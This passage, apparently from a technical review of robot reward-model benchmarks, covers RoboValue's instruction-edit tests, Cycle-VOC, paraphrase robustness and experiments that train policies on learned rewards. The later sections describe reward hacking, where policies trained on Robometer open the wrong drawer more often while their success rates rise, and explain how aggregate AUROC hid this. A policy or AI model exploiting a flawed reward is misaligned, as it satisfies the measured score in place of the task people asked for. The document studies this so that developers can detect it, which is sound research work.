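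The sequence queries suggest that they sometimes can. On the same 22 videos, the VLMs returned almost constant scores, which is sensible when nothing relevant is visible. The direction test counted these scores as failures because the task was progressing out of view. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend scoring such videos separately.

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that explicitly lets models abstain. A model sees a demonstration and a single image from another moment, and must estimate how far the task has advanced. If the image and the demonstration don't match, the correct answer is "N/A", but most VLMs gave a progress score anyway.

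A model can also fail by abstaining too often. InternVL-3.5-38B, an open model, was relatively good at spotting the mismatches, but it also rejected 51.3% of the images it could have judged when they came from a different camera position than the demonstration, compared with 0.5% when the position was the same. It seems to have treated a change of viewpoint as missing evidence. These tests cover mismatched inputs, whereas the drawer video matches its instruction but doesn't show the outcome.

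*SCOPER* (2026), which tests how robots check and correct their own actions, comes closer to what the drawer video requires. Its checks can return "success", "failure" or "ambiguity", and a blocked view doesn't automatically count as failure. After an ambiguous result, the robot can look again before choosing its next action.

More cameras can also help. When GPT-6.1 Sol received three synchronised views in each pair query, its F1 for detecting falling progress rose from 0.348 to 0.514, and the four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved. But swapping which camera counted as the main one changed the predicted direction on some steps for every specialised model tested, even though the images were the same.

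### What the event labels assume

Labeling events removes the need to decide whether a grasp is worth 0.3 or 0.5, but someone must still decide what counts as progress. If a gripper reaches for a mug, closes on empty air and withdraws, the reference in RRM-Bench-1K rises during the attempt and falls when it fails. Under Nie and colleagues' rules, a missed grasp isn't a regression, because the robot never had the mug. A model that keeps its score flat could be correct under their rules but miss both the rise and the fall in RRM-Bench-1K.

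This matters because failed attempts account for about half of the falls in the benchmark. Liang and colleagues record which peaks come from their rules so that nobody confuses them with physical reversals, but the overall falling F1 includes both. A reward function can therefore get a low falling F1 because it departs from a convention or because it misses mistakes. The results for drops and undone achievements are easier to interpret.

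Whether to score task state or action history is also a matter of convention. The two scores end at different values in 73 attempts, more than a third of the total. On 922 steps, the action-history score rises while the task-state score doesn't. When given pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a rise on these steps 9 to 10 percentage points more often than on steps where neither score changed, so they partly reward the robot for acting. For an instruction such as "put the books back", the task-state score is the better reference because the person wants the books on the shelf at the end. For "wave to the visitor", the person wants the action itself, so the benchmark lets some units keep their credit permanently.

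When only the direction of change is specified, most results do not depend on how much each unit is worth. But if a robot puts one mug on the shelf and knocks another off within the same second, the direction depends on which mug counts for more. The ranking of incomplete attempts also depends on how much each unit is worth.

Takeover labels take less work to collect, but they depend on a stronger assumption. Gu and colleagues treat everything from the start of the current stage to the takeover as failure. If the robot approaches a mug correctly for five seconds and fumbles in the sixth, this method can label the good approach as negative progress too. The labels also depend on how long the supervisor waits before stepping in.

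Scoring rules can change the result as much as the labels do. In RoboPulse++, the test set in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, people marked 2,244 intervals as rising or falling. Its scoring rules smooth continuous scores over five frames and ignore the first two and last two readings of each interval. Robometer's F1 for falls was 0.50 on RoboPulse++ and 0.214 on RRM-Bench-1K. The best F1 from any model was 0.63 for falls and 0.92 for rises, so falls were harder to detect under both sets of rules.

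Intervals can also contain accidental clues. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) drew 120 rising and 120 falling intervals from RoboPulse++. Of the rising intervals, 97 opened their recording, compared with 3 of the falling ones. Answering "rising" for opening intervals and "falling" for the rest would therefore be correct 89% of the time without looking at the robot's movements. GPT-6.1 Sol was correct about 90% of the time. To rule out such guesses, Zhao and Yang also played the frames backward and counted only the falling intervals that a model called "falling" forward and "rising" in reverse. GPT-6.1 Sol passed this check on 91 of the 120, so it responds to the movement in most of them.

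People can mark events fairly consistently if someone checks their work. In Nie and colleagues' audit of RoboArena recordings, a third reviewer examined 1,370 trajectories where the human and machine labels conflicted or were incomplete. The reviewer supported the human label in 1,079 cases and the machine label in 230, and left 14 unresolved. A separate audit sampled trajectories where the two labels agreed and found errors in about 3% of them.

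Such handmade labels provide only partial ground truth. They are reliable when an event is visible and everyone accepts the rule for interpreting it, as when a dropped mug stays on the floor. They don't show how large a change should be, and in cases such as the missed grasp they record a decision by the benchmark's designers. *FailBench* (2026), in which more than half of the attempts are failures, needs fewer such decisions because it labels each attempt only as a success or a failure. Its labels therefore can't show whether a score fell at the right moment.

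Researchers have begun to train reward models on event labels as well as test with them. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 robot trajectories, 29,500 of them with labels for individual failure events, and its developers trained a reward model on these labels. A fair test of such a model needs different labels, such as failures that another team marked under its own rules, just as a fair test of a model trained on time labels needs a measure other than VOC.

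## Tests that change the instruction, the history or the scene

Researchers can use a successful recording as an example of failure, without event labels, by pairing it with a counterfactual instruction. If they pair a video of a robot shelving the red mug with "put the blue mug on the shelf", the score should rise clearly less than it does under the original instruction.

Researchers can also change details that shouldn't affect the reward, such as the robot, the tablecloth or the wording of the instruction, as long as its meaning stays the same. If a model has overfitted to its demonstrations, its reward may change with the tablecloth but not with the mug.

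In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and requested rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that ignored the instruction and scored each frame by how much its pixels differed from the previous frame's, so any movement would have earned a reward.

### One video, five instructions

Liu, Du and colleagues built *RoboValue* around such changes. The benchmark covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world, with 3,500 expert demonstrations for training and 2,792 separate test trajectories. A model gets no demonstration of the task in the zero-shot track and one in the one-shot track, either as extra input or for a short round of training. A third track, for models trained on all the demonstrations, has no results yet.

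The simplest measure is success accuracy. It takes every pair of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, and counts how often the success ends with the higher score. Task grounding accuracy (TGA) uses only successful videos and changes the instruction. For video e and instruction l, let Δₑ(l) be the average gain in score from the first 2% of the video to the last 2%. Then

TGA = share of videos e for which Δₑ(l) > max over l′ of Δₑ(l′)

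where l is the correct instruction and l′ runs over the wrong ones. In the cross-task version, the wrong instructions come from other tasks. In the counterfactual version, Liu and colleagues edit the correct instruction in four ways, changing the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. For "stack the three blocks", the edits request a stack of plates, blocks rotated in place, blocks side by side, and a stack of two with one block left over. The correct instruction must beat all four, and a tie counts as a loss.

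Four artificial scoring functions help interpret the results. Random numbers should win one time in five on the counterfactual version, and they scored 21.45 out of 100. A constant and a function that only tracks elapsed time both score 0, because every comparison is a tie. The oracle, a curve based on human annotations, scores 100, but only because it is defined to stay at zero under every wrong instruction.

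### What one demonstration changes

A demonstration can make a model much better at recognising success without making it follow the instruction:

| Model | Demonstrations | Success accuracy | TGA, cross-task | TGA, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | – | 52.34 | 9.85 | 21.45 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B | 1 | 86.36 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| VLAC-8B | 0 | 41.04 | 35.75 | 13.64 |
| VLAC-8B | 1 | 63.60 | 34.87 | 18.37 |
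| ProcVLM-2B | 0 | 62.20 | 20.04 | 14.36 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 1 | 83.04 | 59.73 | 51.39 |

Robo-Dopamine ranks successes above failures 86% of the time but almost never passes the instruction test. Between 64% and 73% of its comparisons in that test are ties, depending on the type of edit. In the rest, the altered instruction gets the higher gain slightly more often than the correct one, so even when the scores differ, the difference carries little information about the request.

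The model's use of a reference demonstration may explain this. Each query includes the demonstration's first and last images. The score for a whole attempt averages three estimates, one of which compares the current state directly with the last image. The model can therefore recognise success by its resemblance to that image, regardless of the text. Liu and colleagues suggest that this anchors its estimates to the demonstrated goal, but they did not test this by removing the reference or replacing it with one from another task. Robo-Dopamine also outputs its score as a percentage, so rounding may explain some of the ties.

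The counterfactual test gives Robo-Dopamine conflicting inputs, because the reference images still show the original task when the text requests another. In normal use, the images and text would agree. But a developer who wants one reward model for many instructions needs the text to affect the reward, and this evidence suggests that Robo-Dopamine would need a new demonstration for each new request. The tested weights are a preview release. The method in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) also uses the history of the attempt, so it may behave differently.

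VLAC receives six frames of the demonstration as extra input, which reduced ties from about half of its comparisons to fewer than 1%. Its counterfactual accuracy still remained below that of random numbers, because its scores often moved in the wrong direction when the instruction changed.

ProcVLM improved most, with counterfactual accuracy rising from 14.36 to 51.39. For each task, Liu and colleagues turned one demonstration into questions about the remaining steps and the percentage completed, then used the answers to train a small add-on to the network. They did not include the demonstration in later queries. After this training, the model gave the correct instruction the higher gain in 80% to 85% of comparisons for each type of edit.

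This before-and-after comparison tests the adaptation, but its result has two possible explanations. The add-on learned from examples that paired the demonstration with the correct instruction, so it may have learned what the task requires, or it may give higher scores whenever that exact sentence appears. Testing the adapted model on paraphrased instructions would distinguish these explanations, but RoboValue includes no paraphrases.

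### A new robot or a new room

For another part of the test set, Liu and colleagues repeated the tasks with a different robot or in different surroundings. In simulation, they drew surfaces from 500 materials, chose among 13 lighting set-ups and added up to 20 irrelevant objects. In the real world, they used two combinations of tablecloth and lighting, with two to four irrelevant objects. They did not train the models any further.

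| ProcVLM-2B | Standard | New robot | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted: success accuracy | 83.04 | 84.01 | 72.45 |
| Adapted: TGA, counterfactual | 51.39 | 45.36 | 39.29 |
| Adapted: VOC × 100 | 91.40 | 86.40 | 77.84 |
| Not adapted: success accuracy | 62.20 | 66.75 | 55.71 |
| Not adapted: TGA, counterfactual | 14.36 | 17.69 | 16.05 |
| Not adapted: VOC × 100 | 51.10 | 53.71 | 45.50 |

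The adapted model lost accuracy on all three measures in new surroundings. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its judgments remaining tied to how the demonstration looked. The version without adaptation also lost about 6 points on success accuracy and VOC, so the demonstration explains only part of the decline on those two measures. Adaptation still clearly helped in the new surroundings.

Small differences between settings mean little. Random numbers should have a success accuracy of 50, but they scored 52.34 in the standard setting and 41.87 with the new robot. Their counterfactual accuracy ranged from 15.55 to 24.26. ProcVLM's 12-point loss on counterfactual instructions is larger than these fluctuations, but not by enough to make its exact size reliable. The decline in VOC is more reliable, since random numbers stayed within half a point of zero on that measure.

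In new surroundings, the VOC of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 fell from 93.05 to 90.82, while the original 8B version's fell from 88.17 to 76.81. Liu and colleagues link the smaller drop to training on edited scenes with unchanged progress labels. This explanation is plausible, but elsewhere they distinguish the preview weights they tested from the later version with this training, so the tested weights may not have had it. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 also differs from the original in other ways.

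### The wrong object again

Among models that received no demonstration, Flora had the highest counterfactual accuracy, at 69.52. (Its scoring component appeared in RRM-Bench-1K as Flora-Rewarder.) The best general-purpose VLM was Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.84, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 50.16 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.72. GPT-6.1 Sol was marginally better than Flora at separating success from failure, with 90.43 against 89.95, so success accuracy alone would not have shown Flora's lead in counterfactual accuracy.

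The general-purpose VLMs did well when the edit changed the action. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct instruction the higher gain in 94% of those comparisons, nearly as often as Flora. Changing the object caused more trouble:

| Model | Correct instruction gains more | Tie | Altered instruction gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 80.8% | 0% | 19.2% |
| ProcVLM-2B, adapted | 80.5% | 0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0% | 0.5% | 31.5% |
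| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2% | 11.1% | 27.7% |
| Robometer-4B | 54.3% | 0% | 45.7% |
| RoboReward-4B | 40.2% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B | 8.7% | 72.1% | 19.2% |

Robometer performs close to chance here, although it scored 82.00 when the wrong instructions came from entirely different tasks. Liang and colleagues similarly found weak detection of wrong placements with RRM-Bench-1K.

RoboReward's counterfactual accuracy is low, at 9.12 for this version, because its five grades often produce ties, which TGA counts as losses. Robo-Dopamine's low accuracy has a different cause. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on altered instructions, and it rarely favours the wrong object. The rule on ties also lowers its success accuracy to 28.10, which looks worse than chance, although a constant reward would score 0 on that measure.

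Liu and colleagues attribute Flora's lead to training data with grades for partial outcomes and individual steps. They did not retrain Flora without those data, and they acknowledge that differences between the models limit how much one can attribute to any single component.

The edits have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues wrote four edits for each of 27 tasks, 108 in all, and reused them for every recording of a task. In 20 tasks, the object edit names something missing from the described scene, such as plates instead of blocks. In the other seven, it reassigns objects that are present, which is closer to a robot choosing the blue mug when the red one stands beside it. One edit seems to leave the correct answer unchanged. The original instruction for setting the table allows any order, while the altered one requires plate, bowl, fork and knife. The benchmark's procedure lists them in that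 order, so a recording that follows it satisfies both instructions. Equal scores for the two instructions would then be correct, but a tie counts as an error.

### Playing forward, backward and again

The remaining tests keep the instruction and change what happens in the video. For Cycle-VOC, Liu and colleagues play a successful video forward and then backward as one continuous sequence. Cycle-VOC averages two correlations, one between the score and rising progress in the first half and one between the score and falling progress in the second. A score that only tracks elapsed time rises in both halves, so its Cycle-VOC is 0. Unlike a separate reversed clip, the second half follows directly from the first, so the model has the first half in its history and elapsed time does not restart.

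Memory-VOC is ordinary VOC on tasks in which similar scenes recur. In one task, the robot presses a button five times, so the image after the second press looks like the image after the fourth. To tell these images apart, a model has to keep track of what the robot has already done, but it could get a perfect score by outputting only the elapsed time.

| Model (scores × 100) | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
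|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.59 | 25.32 | 90.72 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.05 | 89.43 | 2.36 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, one demonstration | 93.05 | 93.74 | 18.84 |
| Flora | 94.17 | 83.36 | 90.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.51 | 96.23 | 89.82 |

TOPReward-32B scores very well on VOC and Memory-VOC but much worse on Cycle-VOC. If its correlation in the forward half was about as high as its VOC, its correlation in the backward half was roughly −0.43, so its score tended to keep rising while the task was being undone. The researchers had removed written timestamps from its input, so the model was not simply reading them. The smaller TOPReward-8B had a lower VOC (81.54) but a higher Cycle-VOC (38.76).

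A high Cycle-VOC also doesn't prove that a model uses memory. A model that scores each image separately gives a frame the same score in both directions, so its Cycle-VOC equals its VOC. LIV, which measures how well a single image matches the text, scored 8.33 on both. A better single-image model could score high on Cycle-VOC, so high Cycle-VOC and Memory-VOC scores are more convincing together. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora have both.

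Several differences could explain their advantage. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-6.1 Sol to keep credit for finished work and withdraw it if the robot undid the work. Flora received up to 64 frames and Robometer only eight, which could easily miss a button press. The benchmark did not vary these settings one at a time. *ProgressCompass* (2026) provides more direct evidence that Robometer lacks context. When other language models supplied context for each judgment and Robometer's weights stayed frozen, its progress error fell from 25.4 to 9.3 and its rank agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.93. However, those helper models were larger than Robometer, so some of the understanding may have come from them.

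### One mistake, three endings

For the recovery test, Liu and colleagues recorded attempts that share an initial mistake and then diverge. While preparing a tea set, for example, the robot drops the teapot's lid. It then leaves the lid where it fell, retrieves it and puts it on the teapot, or tries to retrieve it and drops it again. The score should change as follows:

| What happens after the mistake | During the mistake | During the next stage | Once the outcome is visible |
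|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the error | Falls | Doesn't rise | – |
| It corrects the error | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| It fails to correct the error | Falls | Rises | Falls |

A model gets credit for a recording only if every trend is right. Random scores would be expected to pass a quarter of the recordings in the first row and an eighth in each of the others. That averages to one in six, and the measured rate was 16.83%. The best model, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, passed 38.75%, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed 32.53% and Flora passed 26.50%.

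Robo-Dopamine's main weakness was detecting failed recoveries. Its score rose during 76% of the failed attempts but fell after only 49% of them, no better than chance. However, the test's requirement that the score rise during an attempt is a convention, and a model whose score rose only once the outcome was clear would fail both recovery branches.

Models were also poor at finding when a mistake happened. The benchmark takes the start of the largest fall in the score as the predicted moment and measures its distance from the true moment as a share of the recording's length. The average error was 32% for random scores, 25% for Flora and 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

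### Does the order of the steps matter?

If a robot can shelve two mugs in either order, shelving the red one should earn about the same credit whether it comes first or second. Liu and colleagues calculate the gain for each step in each valid order, then take each step's median gain across the orders. With G for the typical size of these medians and D for the typical deviation from them (both root-mean-square averages), consistency is

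(G − D) / (G + D)

Suppose each mug earns 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Both medians are 0.5 and every deviation is 0.1, so consistency is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the gains were 0.9 and 0.1, consistency would be 0.11.

On a scale where 100 is perfect, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 67.41, Flora 50.86 and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B 39.48. Elapsed time scored 75.45, higher than every model, and the oracle scored only 86.26. A high consistency score alone is therefore not evidence of understanding.

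The measure is also unfair to models that report relative gains. Robo-Dopamine reports each hop as a share of the remaining progress. With four equal steps, the correct hops are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the last step should earn the most. If all orders were equally common, a perfect model of this kind would score only about 15. Liu and colleagues caution that gains have to be interpreted according to what each model's output means. On the tea set, Robo-Dopamine scored −40.98, partly because placing the cup earned much more as the last step than as the first. That score is well below 15, so the use of relative gains does not explain all of the inconsistency.

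### The same request in other words

Unlike a counterfactual instruction, a paraphrase should leave the score unchanged. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 real-robot trajectories with progress labels and 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine for each trajectory. Some paraphrases replace individual words, some change the sentence structure, and others express the action and the goal differently.

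Rewording the instruction could substantially change a VLM's progress score for identical robot behaviour, and even flip its verdict from failure to success. The instability was widespread among proprietary and open models, and grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Using larger models or explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Reward models trained on robot trajectories were much more stable.

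That stability could be good or bad, because a model that always gives the same score would also be unaffected by wording. Robo-Dopamine produces many ties under counterfactual instructions, which would look like excellent robustness in a paraphrase test. Researchers need to run both paraphrase and counterfactual tests on the same model, but RoboValue and RoboRMBench each provide only one of them.

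Outside robot videos, *GridWM-Judge* reports that VLM judges in small grid worlds can also change their verdict depending on the wording, the order of the evidence or the way the scene is drawn. *reWordBench* (2025) trains text reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy under rewording on one difficult set of chat examples. Applied to robots, the same training could also teach a model to ignore small edits that matter, such as "red" becoming "blue", unless the training data include those edits with different scores.

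Memmel and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of the instruction without any training. In their method, also called D&A, a VLM first describes the video without being given the task. A separate query then compares the description with the instruction and an explicit criterion for success. On the trajectory rankings of RBM-EVAL-OOD, a VLM with the criterion but no separate description had a Kendall coefficient of 0.561. Adding the description lowered the coefficient to 0.457, because the descriptions often left out the relevant object. When the first query also listed objects from the scene and the instruction, the coefficient rose to 0.626, higher than without the description.

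### How much should the score change?

Task grounding accuracy depends only on which instruction gets the larger gain. If a video of the red mug gains 0.90 under the correct instruction and 0.89 under the blue mug instruction, the model passes. A policy trained on the model's scores would still earn almost the full reward for fetching the wrong mug. Cycle-VOC and the recovery test have the same limitation, since a tiny fall counts as much as a large one. RoboValue also keeps each model's own scale, so a fall in log probability cannot be compared directly with a fall in predicted seconds.

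Memmel and colleagues used a measure that does take size into account. They paired every video with every instruction and calculated the matching video's share of the total reward under each instruction. With ten videos, a model that ignores the instruction and rewards them all equally scores 10%, and one that gives mismatched videos no reward scores 100%. D&A consistently gave mismatched pairs zero progress, while GVL and TOPReward did not distinguish them from matching pairs.

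Zero is a reasonable target when a video shows a completely different task. A target is harder to set for RoboValue's finer edits, such as an instruction to put exactly three pens in the holder when the robot puts in four.

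## Training a policy on the reward and recording what it does

What a policy learns from the reward determines how large the gap in scores between the red mug and the blue one needs to be. The most direct way to find out is to train a policy on the reward, run it many times and count how often it completes the task. A person or a simulator judges each finished attempt, so nobody needs to know true progress at every moment. Unlike a test on existing recordings, this also covers new behaviour that the policy discovers during training.

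### What a success rate mixes together

Suppose a policy trained on one reward model shelves the red mug in 80% of attempts, and a policy trained on another does so in 50%. The first reward model may be better, but the rest of the training set-up also affects the result. If the robot never lifts the mug while exploring, even a perfect reward gives it little to learn from. On SortColors, for instance, Sapora and colleagues' policies failed whether they were trained on the true reward or the learned one.

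The starting policy also determines which attempts the reward model has to score. If the policy already reaches for the red mug every time, the reward model never has to score a reach for the blue one, so training won't reveal whether it can distinguish the two.

Learning algorithms can also work better with some forms of reward than others. In the Robomimic simulator, Lee and colleagues trained a VLM to predict three kinds of reward from the same kind of episodes: continuous progress, progress in five steps, and success or failure. Policies trained on either kind of progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, but policies trained on the success-or-failure predictions did much worse.

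A control run removes some of this uncertainty. It uses the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but takes its rewards from a person or the simulator. If the control fails too, the original run's failure isn't evidence against the reward model.

### Results on real robots

Lee and colleagues included such a control when they tested RoboReward 8B on a robot arm. They used DSRL, an algorithm that improves a pretrained policy by choosing the random noise from which it generates its movements. Each reward model scored the end of an episode, and each resulting policy had 20 trials per task:

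| Source of the reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The control shows that the algorithm could learn both tasks, so Gemini's rewards probably caused its 10% success rate on the first task. The gap between RoboReward and the person, 10 versus 15 successes in 20 trials each, is less certain because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

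In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained on it. They compared the untrained VLM with checkpoints from different stages of reward training. Most kinds of error probably fall together during training, so the correlation may be weaker among finished models that make different mistakes. A policy can also have high regret even when the reward model's average error is low, as the mug example showed.

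Liang and colleagues, the developers of Robometer, also used DSRL, but with a different robot and starting policy. After about 45 minutes of training on the first task, they obtained these success rates, again over 20 trials:

| Task | Starting policy | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put the corn in the pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

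They attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its maximum score for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. In their set-up, the reward model's output also determined when an episode counted as a success and when the robot should move on to the second stage. A false success therefore rewarded the mistake and ended the episode early. The comparison covers this whole system, and the experiment had no control with human rewards.

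A simulated experiment by the same team better isolates the effect of the reward model. The team trained policies using versions of Robometer that had been trained with and without trajectory comparisons and real failures. On two tasks, with five runs each, policies learned fastest with the version trained on both. That version also had the best rank correlation, so the offline test correctly predicted which version would work best here.

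### Holding the data constant

Exploration drops out of the comparison if every reward model scores the same recordings. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, used this approach on LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks. One fixed policy recorded 4,096 trajectories, of which 2,204 were successful. Each reward system then estimated progress throughout every recording. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping chunks of ten actions and kept a chunk only if

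progress after the chunk − progress before it > 0

They then trained a policy to imitate the remaining chunks. Every policy started from the same pretrained network and followed the same training schedule, so only the choice of chunks differed.

| Source of the progress scores | Chunks kept | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (keep everything) | 100% | 44.2% |
| Robometer | 89.5% | 46.8% |
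| TOPReward with a 32-billion-parameter VLM | 67.9% | 47.6% |
| ARS | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Simulator state | 57.2% | 66.5% |

ARS (Agentic Reward System), the researchers' own method, uses a general-purpose VLM without further training. One agent proposes a timeline of events, and a second inspects the video again to check and correct the timeline before drawing the progress curve. TOPReward and ARS kept almost the same share of chunks, so the 10-point difference between their policies comes from which chunks they kept.

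Training on the simulator's scores raised success by 22.3 points, which shows how much improvement was available. ARS achieved 61% of that gain and Robometer 12%. Without the simulator's result, a reader could not tell whether Robometer's gain was small because its scores were poor or because the data allowed little improvement.

The protocol suits some forms of reward output better than others. As in RRM-Bench-1K, Robometer scored only eight frames per recording, here roughly 56 frames apart, so it could easily miss a ten-action mistake. Hu and colleagues tried more frames and sliding windows but saw no improvement. Two other reward models gave many neighbouring frames identical scores, and the rule discarded more than 86% of the chunks they scored. Policies trained on the remaining chunks did worse than the policy that imitated all the data.

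On a real robot that fastened three screws on a washing machine, imitating demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 58.0%. Adding all the recorded rollouts lowered it to 50.5%, while adding only the chunks that ARS selected raised it to 72.0%. Each figure comes from 200 trials of one trained policy.

This protocol measures how well a reward model sorts behaviour that another policy has already produced. The policy in training can't try new behaviour, so it can't discover a mistake that earns a high score and then repeat it. A reward model could therefore do well under this protocol and still be unsafe to optimise.

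### More successes and more wrong drawers

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the reward and recorded more than whether they succeeded. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the drawer above it stood partly open. If the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. The simulator measured both drawers, but the reward models saw only camera images.

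The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained copies of it with PPO for 5,040 episodes each, then ran every copy from the same 512 starting conditions. They did five training runs each for Robometer and the simulator's completion signal, and three for RoboReward-8B:

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
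|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Training on Robometer made the robot better at opening the middle drawer, but it increased wrong-object failures by about as much. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought the training had worked. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the completion signal gave similar results. Wrong-object failures barely changed in the control, which rules out the explanation that any training on this task makes the robot pull more drawers.

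The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot arm without further training. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward, split among three policies trained on that reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the completion signal. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures is about 4 to 25 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

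Robometer's earlier results don't contradict this. Liang and colleagues used different tasks and reported success rates, which can rise even as a particular kind of failure becomes more common. They also ran only 20 trials per policy, so a rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25% would mean about three failures before training and five after, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

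### Why the accuracy check passed

A developer would normally test the reward model before training a policy on it, by checking whether it scores successes above failures. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5.

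On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = w · AUROC(wrong object) + (1 − w) · AUROC(other failures)

where w is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so w is 0.17. Most of the other failures achieved little, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The sum is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

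The overall figure could hardly have revealed the problem, because it would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if Robometer had separated the two perfectly.

Luo and colleagues also rescored the recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. With an instruction to open the top drawer, Robometer gave an average score of 0.747 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and only 0.602 to those that had opened the top one. Its scores evidently depended on whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but not on which drawer it named. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin. Robometer had given little false credit in RRM-Bench-1K, so a good result on one collection of failures doesn't necessarily carry over to another scene.

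### How training changes the mix of outcomes

Training can make wrong-object failures, such as opening the wrong drawer, more common even when the reward model scores them below successes. This can happen if those failures score higher than the attempts they replace.

The argument starts from an idealised form of training that raises the average reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let qᵢ be the probability of trajectory i under the starting policy, pᵢ its probability after training, and rᵢ its score. Training maximises

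sum of pᵢ · rᵢ − η · sum of pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The temperature η sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to each probability must therefore equal the same constant:

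rᵢ − η · log(pᵢ / qᵢ) − η = constant

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ · exp(rᵢ / η) / Z

where Z is again the normalising factor. Training multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its score divided by the temperature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy succeeds in 15% of attempts, handles the wrong object in 15% and fails in some other way in 70%. The reward model gives these outcomes scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20, so it ranks them correctly. At a temperature of 0.25, the multipliers before dividing by Z are exp(2.8) = 16.4, exp(2.6) = 13.5 and exp(0.8) = 2.2. Lower temperatures allow stronger optimisation:

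| Temperature | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Success and wrong-object failures both grow at first because both replace low-scoring failures. One starts to grow at the other's expense only once the low-scoring failures have almost disappeared. A developer might well stop training before then because success had nearly tripled. If the wrong object scored 0.75 instead of 0.65, the last row would be 8% success and 92% wrong-object failures, so success would end below its starting level.

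Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if and only if its average score is above the average over all attempts. That overall average is 0.34 in the example. In the drawer experiment it was 0.32, and both wrong-object failures (0.61) and successes (0.64) averaged above it.

Luo and colleagues tested the formula on the starting policy's 512 attempts, setting the temperature to match the rise in score that training had reached. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training also creates new ones, so the predicted and measured changes won't necessarily be close in size.

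A simpler set-up, in which a learner could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy, fits the theory much better. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Some of these runs also showed the second pattern from the example. In one, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

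### Predicting the failure before training

Because the rule uses only the starting policy's behaviour, Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that developers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once from the evaluation's starting conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
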